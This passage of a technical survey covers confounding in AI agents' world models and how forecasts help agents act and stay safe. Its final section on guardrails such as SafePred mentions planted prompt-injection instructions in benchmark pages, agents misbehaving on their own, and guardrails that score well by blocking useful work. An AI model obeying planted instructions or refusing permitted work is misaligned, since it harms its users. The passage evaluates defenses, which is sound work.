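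Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this difference. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of next state $s'$ among recorded cases in which somebody took action $a$ in state $s$. $P(s' \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a))$ is the probability of $s'$ if the agent takes $a$ in state $s$ without knowing the hidden reason. Ordinary training on records estimates $P(s' \mid s, a)$, but checking an action before execution requires $P(s' \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a))$.

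### A repair tool that seems to destroy data

Suppose that 20% of a company's disks are failing. Operators notice signs of this that nobody logs, and run a repair tool on 90% of failing disks and 10% of healthy ones. Without the tool, 60% of failing disks and 1% of healthy ones lose data. The tool halves both rates. For 10,000 disks, the expected numbers are:

| | Tool run | Of these, data lost | Tool not run | Of these, data lost |
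|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing disks | 1,800 | 540 | 200 | 120 |
| Healthy disks | 800 | 4 | 7,200 | 72 |
| All disks | 2,600 | 544 (21%) | 7,400 | 192 (2.6%) |

The logs don't record which disks were failing, so they contain only the figures in the bottom row. A model trained on them forecasts data loss in 21% of cases with the tool and 2.6% without it. A planner that relied on this forecast would stop using the tool, and data would then be lost on 12.8% of disks rather than the forecast 2.6%.

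Let $u$ be the hidden cause, here the condition of the disk. The two probabilities are

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s, a),$$

$$P(s' \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\,P(u \mid s).$$

The lower equation, the adjustment formula, differs only in the weights. Of the disks that operators chose to repair, 69% were failing, compared with 20% of all disks. With the 20% weight, running the tool on every disk gives a loss rate of $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.005 = 6.4\%$, and never running it gives $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.01 = 12.8\%$.

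Testing the model on held-out records won't reveal the mistake, because the same operators produced those records and 21% is the right figure in them. An ensemble won't reveal it either, since all its networks will predict 21%.

### When the records give the right answer

The two probabilities agree if the hidden cause doesn't affect the result, or if the choice of action carries no information about that cause beyond what the state already shows. The second condition holds when someone chose the actions at random, or when the predictor's input includes everything that influenced the choice.

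It therefore matters who produced the records. PETS and DreamerV3 choose actions from observations that they also store, so no hidden reason can influence the choice. The same is true of recorded sessions of language-model agents, if the predictor sees the agent's full history and instructions. Accuracy scores don't measure this advantage of fine-tuning on an agent's own transitions.

Recordings of people are riskier to train on because people can act on information the model doesn't have. A Minecraft player who remembers where the diamonds are will dig there. Dreamer 4's context covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so the model may overestimate how often digging would turn up diamonds for an agent that doesn't know where they are.

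The adjustment formula also needs examples of each action under each hidden condition. *Causal Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Observational Data* (Zhu, Yu and Zhang, 2022) calls this the positivity assumption. If operators had used the repair tool on every failing disk, no record would show what happens to a failing disk without it.

### Effects mistaken for causes

A policy that learns by imitation can go wrong in a related way. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded driver's braking very well. On the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. De Haan and colleagues call this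 causal misidentification, or causal confusion.

On the server, operators might switch a disk to maintenance mode just after starting a repair. A policy that copied them could learn to repair only disks already in maintenance mode, and so would never start a repair.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the expert's previous action to a policy's inputs in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Policies with this input predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but some needed many more demonstrations to perform well, and others never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the policy's predictions of the expert's actions but made it play worse.

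*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the researchers had planted that cue. But de Haan and colleagues also cite another group's driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the misleading information was part of the ordinary data. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. When it drove, it covered about half the distance of the other policy and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the collision counts varied widely.

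As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then experiment to find the right subset. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree, or run the candidates and compare their rewards. The method in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) works without asking the expert or using rewards, but it requires the ability to set the system's starting state. The copycat study's method works from recordings alone, because the researchers already know that the misleading cue is the previous action.

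### An agent's own choice as evidence

A model that predicts both actions and results can draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices, without being told where the prize was, learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

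Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. If $\theta$ is the hidden cause, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result, then the model's belief should depend on who chose the action:

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents the evidence that an informed expert's choice gives about the hidden cause. It must be dropped when an agent chooses the action itself, because the agent's own choice gives no evidence about that cause.

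In the disk example, a model that keeps the factor raises the probability that a disk is failing from 20% to 69% when the agent runs the tool, and lowers it to 2.7% when the agent leaves the disk alone. The drop is more dangerous because it makes the disk look healthy when the agent has done nothing.

In another demonstration, a model imitated an expert who picked the best of five slot machines 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs shown. It found the best machine in all three runs when it treated its choices as interventions instead.

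More demonstrations don't solve the problem. Training can solve it if an expert who knows the hidden cause can say what the right action would have been in each situation the agent reaches, but recordings alone can't provide these corrections. The error is small when observations already reveal the hidden cause. For example, if an error log plainly shows that a disk is failing, the decision to repair it adds no information about the disk's condition.

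### World models that correct for hidden causes

*Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a world model that estimates hidden constants, such as an object's mass or friction, from a sequence of observations. The model then predicts what would have happened if an object had started somewhere else or been absent. In the paper's tests, this approach improved these predictions and reduced the experience an agent needed to learn.

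The proof requires that the hidden factors stay constant, account for all the confounding, and can be estimated correctly given enough data. The method also applies the do-operator to the state and averages over actions. It therefore estimates the effect of a disk being healthy more directly than the effect of the agent repairing it, and it doesn't correct for operators' unrecorded reasons for acting.

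Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, address the case where an expert had information missing from the records. In their simulated intensive-care unit, doctors choose treatments knowing whether a patient is at high risk, but the records omit this. The method uses earlier and current observations as indirect signs (proxies) of the hidden risk to work out the reward a new policy would earn.

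The correction needs an extra observation that serves as a proxy for the unknown starting state. The hidden context must also last from step to step, because otherwise past observations contain no information about it. Certain matrices that relate the full state to past observations must also be invertible, so that the calculation can recover the hidden state from those observations.

The example doesn't meet the last condition. It has four visible health states and two risk levels, so one of the matrices is eight by four and can't be inverted. The formal result therefore doesn't cover the simulation, in which the corrected model produced about 1.4% more reward than the uncorrected one and more accurate rollouts from the second step on.

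Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct only the reward, which is a more basic limitation for checking actions. Their transition model still estimates what followed when the expert acted, so in the disk example it would keep the 69% weight.

### What text adds

Language models learn largely from text, which is in some ways a worse record than a log because people write about what is unusual. Suppose administrators ran the repair tool on 1,000 randomly chosen disks and lost data on 64, then wrote about every loss but only 1 in 100 uneventful repairs. The text would contain 64 accounts of data loss and about 9 of success, and a model trained on these frequencies would estimate the risk at 87% instead of 6.4%. Writers also leave out their reasons for acting. Ortega and colleagues count a writer's intentions and emotional state among the hidden causes, and warn that training a model on its own output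 only confirms its biases.

But text can also include information that a log of actions can't. A manual may say that the tool halves the risk of data loss, or a report may describe a trial in which a coin toss decided which disks to repair. A correct sentence of that kind would help a predictor more than all 10,000 records.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that a system trained only on other agents' behaviour can learn a strategy for discovering causes, which is to experiment first and then use what it finds. Explanations in the training data help it learn the strategy. But the paper says that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and that models fine-tuned through their own actions should be more robust. The strategy also requires trying actions out, so it can't help an agent predict beforehand the effect of a deletion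 that can't be undone.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, note that language models had achieved record scores on causal reasoning benchmarks, but researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning causally. Tests that carry out an action and record the result are a more direct measure of how well models predict the effects of interventions. In Lin's Scratch tests, for example, every model predicted changes better when the prompt included the program. But these tests contain no confounded records, so they can't show whether a model would make the repair-tool mistake.

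A tester could check for this by describing the same disk and repair to the model twice, saying once that an experienced operator chose the disk and once that a scheduler picked it at random. A good model would predict more data loss when the operator chose the disk. For an agent with no inside information, the model should predict the same loss as in the scheduler's case.

### What capable agents must have learned

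Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must have learned if it copes with changes in its environment. They consider changes that act on one variable at a time, such as fixing its value, and random mixtures of these changes, and they assume the agent knows which change has occurred. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of the kind they study, the agent's optimal choices under all such mixtures determine the causal model of everything that affects its reward. If the choices are slightly worse than optimal, they determine an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links.

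The proof looks for the point at which the agent's best choice switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a disk is failing. An experimenter announces that the disk is an ordinary one with probability $q$, and that otherwise someone has deliberately broken it. The agent should switch its guess when

$$0.2\,q + (1-q) = 0.5,$$

which gives $q = 0.625$. Anyone who sees the agent switch there can work out that 20% of ordinary disks are failing without examining a disk.

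This theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to decisions that do. The algorithm in a short earlier version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, recovers the probabilities for every variable except those that the decision affects directly, and a forecast of the action's effects would need the missing probabilities.

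The theorem also doesn't let an agent learn causes that its data don't reveal. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causal model, the agent can't learn it and therefore can't cope with all the changes. The company's logs are consistent with the repair tool being either helpful or harmful, so an agent trained only on those logs has no basis for deciding which it is.

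Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that act on their environment to reach many different goals. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals that the agent must achieve in order. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, with

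$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method amounts to offering the agent a choice between two bets. The agent runs a command 100 times, and its first action commits it to betting either that a certain result will occur at most $k$ times or that it will occur more than $k$ times. If the result has a probability of 0.3 on each run, a good agent switches from one bet to the other when $k$ is near 30.

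The bound is weak for rare events. With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, it limits the error to 0.11 for a probability of 0.5. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the logs, the limit is 0.0067, nearly seven times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about that danger. Guaranteeing an error smaller than the probability would require goals about 2,200 subgoals deep. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate goals without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

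The theorem assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other. A permanent deletion breaks this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the environments where a check matters most. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which rules out hidden causes. Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models in their experiment, even from agents that failed completely at some goals, but those agents had learned from random actions, which can't be confounded.

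*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and may act randomly, if $\delta$ is below one half. The goals must refer to the true state, because an agent whose goals refer only to observations need not know the hidden state. For example, an agent whose goal is to make a screen show that a disk is healthy may learn nothing about the disk.

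Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices contain a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also leave open whether today's language-model agents are capable enough to meet the proof's conditions. Either way, a model extracted from a planner may share the planner's biases.

### Randomize, record or bound

The disk example shows how much the remedies can differ:

| Method | Estimated loss, tool on every disk | Estimated loss, tool on none |
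|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 20.9% | 2.6% |
| Adjusting for an alarm that is 90% accurate | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| Adjusting for the disk's true condition | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Large randomized trial | about 6.4% | about 12.8% |
| Bounds without assumptions | 5.4% to 79.4% | 1.9% to 27.9% |
| Bounds if the tool never causes a loss | 5.4% to 7.4% | 7.4% to 27.9% |

A randomized trial is the most reliable option because random assignment does not depend on hidden factors that also affect data loss. With 1,000 disks in each group, the expected difference is about five times its standard error, which is convincing, but with 100 it is only about 1.5 times, so the smaller trial could easily mislead. The larger trial would lead to about 64 extra data losses in the group without the tool. To test an action such as deleting the only copy of the logs, the company would have to make copies and run the trial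 on those.

Recording the operator's reasons is much easier. If operators had logged each disk's condition, the adjustment formula would give the right answer from existing data. An incomplete record can still lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the logs contain an alarm that fires for 90% of failing disks and 10% of healthy ones, and operators judge the disks independently of it. Adjusting for the alarm as if it were the disk's true condition reduces the bias, but the tool still appears to triple the risk.

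Proxy methods are meant to remove the remaining error. They combine several imperfect signs, such as alarms on successive days, to estimate how unreliable each one is. These methods depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data.

Zhu and colleagues use a different kind of variable that lies between the action and its result. In their medical example, it is the amount of a drug that the patient takes, which may differ from the prescription. They use it to reweight the records so that training reflects what happens when an agent chooses the action. The method improved learning on modified versions of a pendulum task. The variable must carry the action's whole effect and must not itself depend on the hidden cause. Whether an unreliable job queue ran the tool might qualify, but the number of disk sectors repaired wouldn't, because failing disks have more damage.

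When the bias is unknown, an analyst can still calculate bounds on how large it could be. Operators ran the tool on 26% of disks, and 5.4% of all disks both received the tool and lost data. Nobody knows what the tool would have done to the other 74%. The loss rate with the tool on every disk could therefore be anywhere from 5.4%, if none of those other disks lost data, to 79.4%, if all of them did. A cautious safety filter would have to use the higher figure, so it would block a useful repair.

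The range becomes much narrower if engineers know from the mechanism that the tool never causes a loss that would not have happened anyway. Running it on every disk then can't raise the loss rate above the 7.4% in the existing records, and never running it can't lower the rate below 7.4%. Using the tool everywhere is therefore at least as safe as never using it, even though it looked eight times as dangerous in the same logs.

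## Do agents choose better actions when they can preview the results?

A biased predictor can still help an agent if it ranks the available actions correctly, but even accurate predictions are useless if the agent ignores them. *PatchWorld* (2026) tested world models written as program code in seven text environments. The variant that predicted best did not lead to the best choices when an agent used it to look one step ahead. Researchers therefore have to measure task success with and without previews to find out whether previews help.

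An agent that simulates five actions also calls a language model many more times than one that acts without previewing. The extra calls might help even if the forecasts were nonsense, because they make the agent reconsider. A fair test gives both agents the same amount of computation, but few published comparisons do this.

### Comparing clicks before making one

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with two other web agents. A reactive agent picks its next action from the current page without looking ahead. A tree-search agent actually clicks through the site, and to go back, it resets the site and repeats its earlier steps. Tree search could run only on VisualWebArena, a set of websites hosted on the researchers' own machines, because the other two benchmarks use live sites, which can't be reset.

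| Success rate | World model | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | None | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | None | 26.2% | – | – |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer completed 118 of the 437 tasks, and the reactive agent completed 88. The gain on any one benchmark could be due to chance (on Mind2Web-Live it is five tasks), but the combined gain across all three is fairly convincing. Tree search completed six more tasks than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, but it took 12 to 16 minutes per task. WebDreamer took three to four minutes, and the reactive agent took less than a minute and a half.

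WebDreamer thus ran for two to three times as long as the reactive agent, so comparing the two can't separate the benefit of the forecasts from the benefit of extra computation. Comparing WebDreamer's results with the two small models is more informative. Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on recorded page changes, so the models are the same size and do the same job in the same procedure. WebDreamer completed 91 tasks with the untrained model, three more than the reactive agent, and 111 with the trained one. Most of the benefit therefore came from better forecasts. Consistent with this, WebDreamer lost most of its gain without the simulation, and forecasts of changes helped WMA while forecasts of whole pages did not.

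Previews can save computation when actions take a lot of it to run. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, use forecasts to discard weak machine-learning solutions before running them. Their agent was six times as fast as a baseline that relied on running its solutions, and did 6% better. *SWE-World* (2026) previews finished work instead of single actions. Its model forecasts how each of several attempts at a coding task would do in the final tests, and the agent submits the one with the best forecast. The fair comparison is with an agent that makes the same number of attempts and picks one at random.

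### Asking before buying

An agent can also use a preview to check a single action that can't be undone before taking it. In the WebShop environment, an agent looks for a product that fits a description, and checking out ends the episode. Li and colleagues had agents first simulate the checkout in their fine-tuned world model. An agent bought the product only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. The columns give the maximum number of checks per episode.

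| Success rate | 0 checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |

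All seven agents did better with checks than without, whatever the limit on the number of checks, but allowing more checks did not always help. GPT-5 gained almost three points with up to four checks, but most of that gain disappeared with up to 50.

Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to distribution shift. Each check adds to the history that the agent reads, which moves its behaviour away from the sessions the world model was trained on, so the forecasts become less accurate. GPT-4o produced those training sessions, and it is the only agent that gained from every increase in the limit, which fits this explanation.

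The reversal may also be due to chance. Judging by the decimals, each GPT-5 score is probably based on about 200 tasks, which would mean a standard error of 3.5 points, more than GPT-5 gained or lost. With 50 checks instead of four, four agents scored lower and three scored higher.

A simple model shows how good the checks were. Suppose that the product an agent wants to buy is right with probability $s$, and that the world model approves right purchases with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If every rejection led to a fresh, independent choice and the agent could check without limit, its final success rate $P$ would satisfy

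$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{t}{f}.$$

GPT-4o's rise from 29.4% to 36.7% corresponds to $t/f \approx 1.4$. A checker that approved 90% of right purchases and 10% of wrong ones would have raised GPT-4o to 79%. So either the world model was barely able to separate good purchases from bad ones, or the agent seldom found anything better after a rejection. Under this formula, extra checks never lower the success rate as long as $t$ is larger than $f$. If GPT-5's decline is real, it must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the shift in behaviour that Li and colleagues describe, or the agent running out of steps while still shopping.

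The experiment doesn't control for extra computation. When the model rejects a purchase, the agent gets a second chance, which might help an agent that buys too early whether or not the rejection was justified. GPT-4-turbo, which nearly doubled its score with two checks, may be such an agent. Rejecting purchases at random, at the same rate as the model does, would measure this effect.

### An exact simulator

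For their agent tasks, Qian and colleagues eliminated prediction error by using a copy of the environment in its current state as the "world model", so a preview ran the action under the environment's true dynamics. Nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text, attempted four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a place in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Each model attempted 684 episodes under each of three conditions. In the first, it wasn't told about this simulator; in the second, it could choose when to use it; and in the third, it was told to simulate before every real action.

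| Model | Success, no simulator | Success, optional | Success, forced | Episodes with a simulation when optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
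| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could use the simulator, by four to eight points. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two points. Requiring the models to simulate made all nine do worse. GPT-5 never used the simulator in 11% of episodes, despite its instructions.

To find out why, Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model's attempts at the same task with and without the simulator and name the main reason for any difference. Its answer matched a person's in 82% of 60 cases. Simulations helped mostly by improving the agent's plan or its understanding of the situation. When they hurt, agents often repeated the same actions or kept making new plans without carrying any out. Other agents wasted simulations, misread them, or lost track of the goal. Qian and colleagues conclude that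 agents struggle to decide what to simulate, what the result means and when to act on it, and that a better world model alone would not fix this.

They also found that episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. An agent stuck on a hard task will probably simulate more, so this doesn't show that simulating causes failure. Qian and colleagues also read repeated calls as a sign of uncertainty.

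Much of the harm from forced simulation may come from the turns it uses up, rather than from the previews themselves. An episode ends after 15 turns, and each simulation takes one. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini spent about 12 of its 14 turns on simulations, which left two for real moves, compared with nine when it had no simulator. Across the nine models, the average number of real turns fell from 8.6 to 4.6. Qian and colleagues include simulated turns in episode length and see no meaningful difference between the conditions, although by that count the average rose from 8.6 to 12.7.

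The turn limit explains much less of the decline when simulation was optional, since the models still took about eight real turns per episode. But part of that decline may be unrelated to the forecasts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in 1 of 300 navigation episodes, yet 31% of its navigation results differed from those it got when it had no simulator, about half for the better and half for the worse. Either the longer instructions changed how the model behaved, or its results vary a lot from run to run. The frozen lake instructions also described the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", which gave agents a reason to doubt previews that were exact.

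The frozen lake was also the task where previews helped GPT-5 most. One wrong step there ends the episode and can't be undone, like a permanent deletion on a server. GPT-5 crossed in 77% of episodes without the simulator, 89% when it could choose to use it and 91% when it had to. These results suggest that a capable agent can benefit from previews, but they may not generalize. There were only 64 such episodes, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on the same task fell from 61% to 45% when it had the option of using the simulator.

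In a separate test, the models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show them a scene from another angle or after a change. Having the generator barely changed their accuracy, and GPT-5 never used it unless forced.

### Who decides what to simulate

WebDreamer improved with forecasts that were imperfect, while most of Qian and colleagues' agents did worse even with perfect ones. The most likely explanation is that the systems use forecasts differently. WebDreamer follows a fixed procedure that determines what to simulate and how to use the results, so the planner doesn't have to decide. Its simulations also don't use up steps, and it needed about as many real actions per task as the reactive agent. Qian and colleagues' agents had to make these decisions themselves, with real and simulated results mixed in one history.

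Forecasts are also more informative when an agent compares several candidate actions. Qian and colleagues found that agents tend to use the simulator to confirm a single guess, especially on the picture questions. They recommend that an agent simulate several possibilities instead. On the server with the full disk, an agent that simulates only the deletion sees 300 GB become free and takes this as confirmation. If it also simulates moving the logs to the archive, it sees that this frees the same 300 GB and keeps the logs, and that difference should decide its choice.

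Li and colleagues' checkout test lies in between. A rule determines when to simulate, but the agent simulates only one purchase at a time, so it can learn that this purchase will probably fail but not which other one would succeed.

This explanation fits the results, but it is untested because the experiments also differ in their tasks, models and kinds of forecast. Running WebDreamer's procedure on Qian and colleagues' exact simulator would test it directly. The newest models in these three sets of experiments are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Since only the GPT-5 models benefited from free use of the simulator, later models may use it better.

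### Training an agent to use forecasts

Qian and colleagues doubt that prompting can teach an agent when to simulate, and propose training instead. Yu's PreVision method tests a related idea by adding verified forecasts to a coding agent's reasoning during training. Compared with training without forecasts, it raised success by 10.4 percentage points on the SWE-MM repository tasks and by 7.7 points on a combined set of repository tasks from SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. These gains are larger than those of most agents in the checkout experiment, and the trained agent needs no separate world model when it runs.

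Such gains are easy to misread, however, because training to predict may improve an agent in ways that have nothing to do with prediction. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested this with a control like the placebo in a drug trial. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to predict what it would observe after each action, and rewarded predictions that resembled the true observation. A second copy earned its reward for resembling an observation that belonged to a different action. A third got its reward by coin flip. On household tasks, with a list of permitted actions in the prompt, the results were:

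| Reward in training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on wrong observations made the model much worse at prediction, but it kept 89% of the gain in success per attempt. Even a model trained with random rewards kept 73%. When Che and colleagues removed the list of permitted actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded in 9% of attempts, compared with about 14% for the other two.

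The starting model's frequent mistakes seem to explain this. On the household tasks, 63% of its steps failed to produce an action that the environment would carry out, and it spent a quarter of its steps in repetitive loops. All three kinds of training greatly reduced both problems. The trained models also compared alternative actions more often before choosing one.

These results don't count against WebDreamer, which consults a forecast before each action and did better with a better predictor of the same size. They are relevant to claims that learning to predict makes an agent act better. Li and colleagues, for example, report that agents succeeded more often on household and science tasks when they trained as world models before learning to act. Their baseline skipped the first stage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the knowledge gained in that stage from the effect of more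 training.

PreVision has a stronger baseline because its baseline agent also trained on the tasks. But the inserted forecasts might help just by making the agent pause and reason at important moments. Training another copy of the agent on forecasts from different patches would show how much of the 10.4 points depends on the forecasts being true.

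## Do guardrails that forecast consequences make language-model agents safer?

Success rates measure whether forecasts help an agent finish its work, but not whether they stop it from doing damage in the process. Tests of guardrails therefore count broken rules, successful attacks and harmful requests carried out. An agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on all of these, so a guardrail can score well just by blocking actions. To judge a guardrail fairly, evaluators have to compare the harm it prevents with the useful work it blocks, and check whether any improvement comes from the forecast.

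### How SafePred reaches a decision

SafePred, a guardrail by Chen and colleagues, forecasts an action's short- and long-term consequences, scores the action on the rules it would break, and sends it back for revision if the score is above a threshold. Before the task starts, a language model turns the owner's safety documents into a list of rules without duplicates. SafePred adds a general rule that every action must serve the task.

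The world model is a prompted language model. It receives the proposed action, a text version of the screen, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and the most recent steps (up to seven in the experiments). Its long-term forecast covers whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle or do something irreversible. If SafePred rejects the log deletion, for example, the agent revises both that step and its whole plan, so that it doesn't propose the deletion again a few steps later.

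Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable on screens that change or that an attacker can tamper with, so their model makes its long-term forecast by judging the rest of the task directly, in words. This avoids accumulating errors, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on the written rules.

In one recorded case, the agent needed administrator rights to run a script and was about to type the word "password" at the prompt. The world model predicted this and flagged the risk that a password entered this way could be exposed in logs or scripts. The agent then stopped and waited for a person to enter the real password.

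### What SafePred's scores show

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the planner and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm has desktop tasks in which the agent may misbehave on its own or encounter a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted by an attacker. WASP places such instructions in GitHub and Reddit pages. The reported percentages imply 100 tasks on OS-Harm and 84 on WASP.

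| | OS-Harm: complied | Succeeded | Both | WASP: complied | Succeeded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87% | 22% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Rules in the planner's prompt | 92% | 17% | 14% | 89.3% | 61.9% | 58.3% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 23% | 92.9% | 76.2% | 67.9% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 34% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 96.4% |

The "both" columns are the most informative, because an agent can't score well in them by doing nothing. SafePred is well ahead in these columns, especially on WASP.

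It is less clear how much of this comes from forecasting. Simply showing the planner the rules produced most of the gain in compliance on WASP. HarmonyGuard, which checks actions against the rules and gives feedback without forecasting, came within four tasks of SafePred's compliance there. When both systems labelled individual recorded steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%. SafePred has a larger advantage in finishing tasks, which suggests that its advice and revised plans help more than its ability to spot danger.

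A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks and success on OS-Harm. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's rules from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so the guardrail had a good description of what the tests would penalize. A company's own documents may describe its risks less well.

The claim that SafePred handles long-term risks better rests on very few cases. Chen and colleagues list 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or altered permissions, but these are 22 tasks in two versions each. With SafePred, compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%, or from 41 tasks to 44. If three violations fell at random among the 88 runs (44 with the guardrail and 44 without), all three would be in the same group about one time in four. A general safety prompt also reached 100% compliance on these tasks, but the agent completed only one of them with that prompt.

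The paper gives SafePred's success rate on the long-term tasks as 35%. That can't be right, because no whole number of tasks out of 44 gives 35.0%. It is, however, the success rate for all 100 tasks. SafePred succeeded on 42.9% of the 56 short-term tasks, or 24 of them, which leaves

$$\frac{35 - 24}{44} = 25\%.$$

Without a guardrail, the figure was 10 out of 44, or 22.7%, so the gain is one task. The paper's table implies a gain of twelve points.

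Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) got much less favourable results in *DreamGuard*, which compared SafePred with their own guardrail on four other benchmarks. SafePred flagged between 15% and 38% of unsafe runs. On one benchmark it flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44% of the safe ones. The scoring did not count good advice, which seems to be SafePred's strength, and SafePred's rules may have fitted these benchmarks less closely. Still, the results are a reason not to expect 97% compliance elsewhere.

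### Five other forecasts

Other guardrails forecast different things. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) first screens the user's request, then predicts in words what each tap on a phone will do. It refuses to continue if it labels the request or the action unsafe. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model called VANGUARD to summarize how the rest of the run will go, then use that summary to judge the run.

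*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) predicts the state after a tool call and which tools would be dangerous in that state. It then withholds those tools and lets the agent continue with the others. If the predicted state is itself unsafe, it blocks the call.

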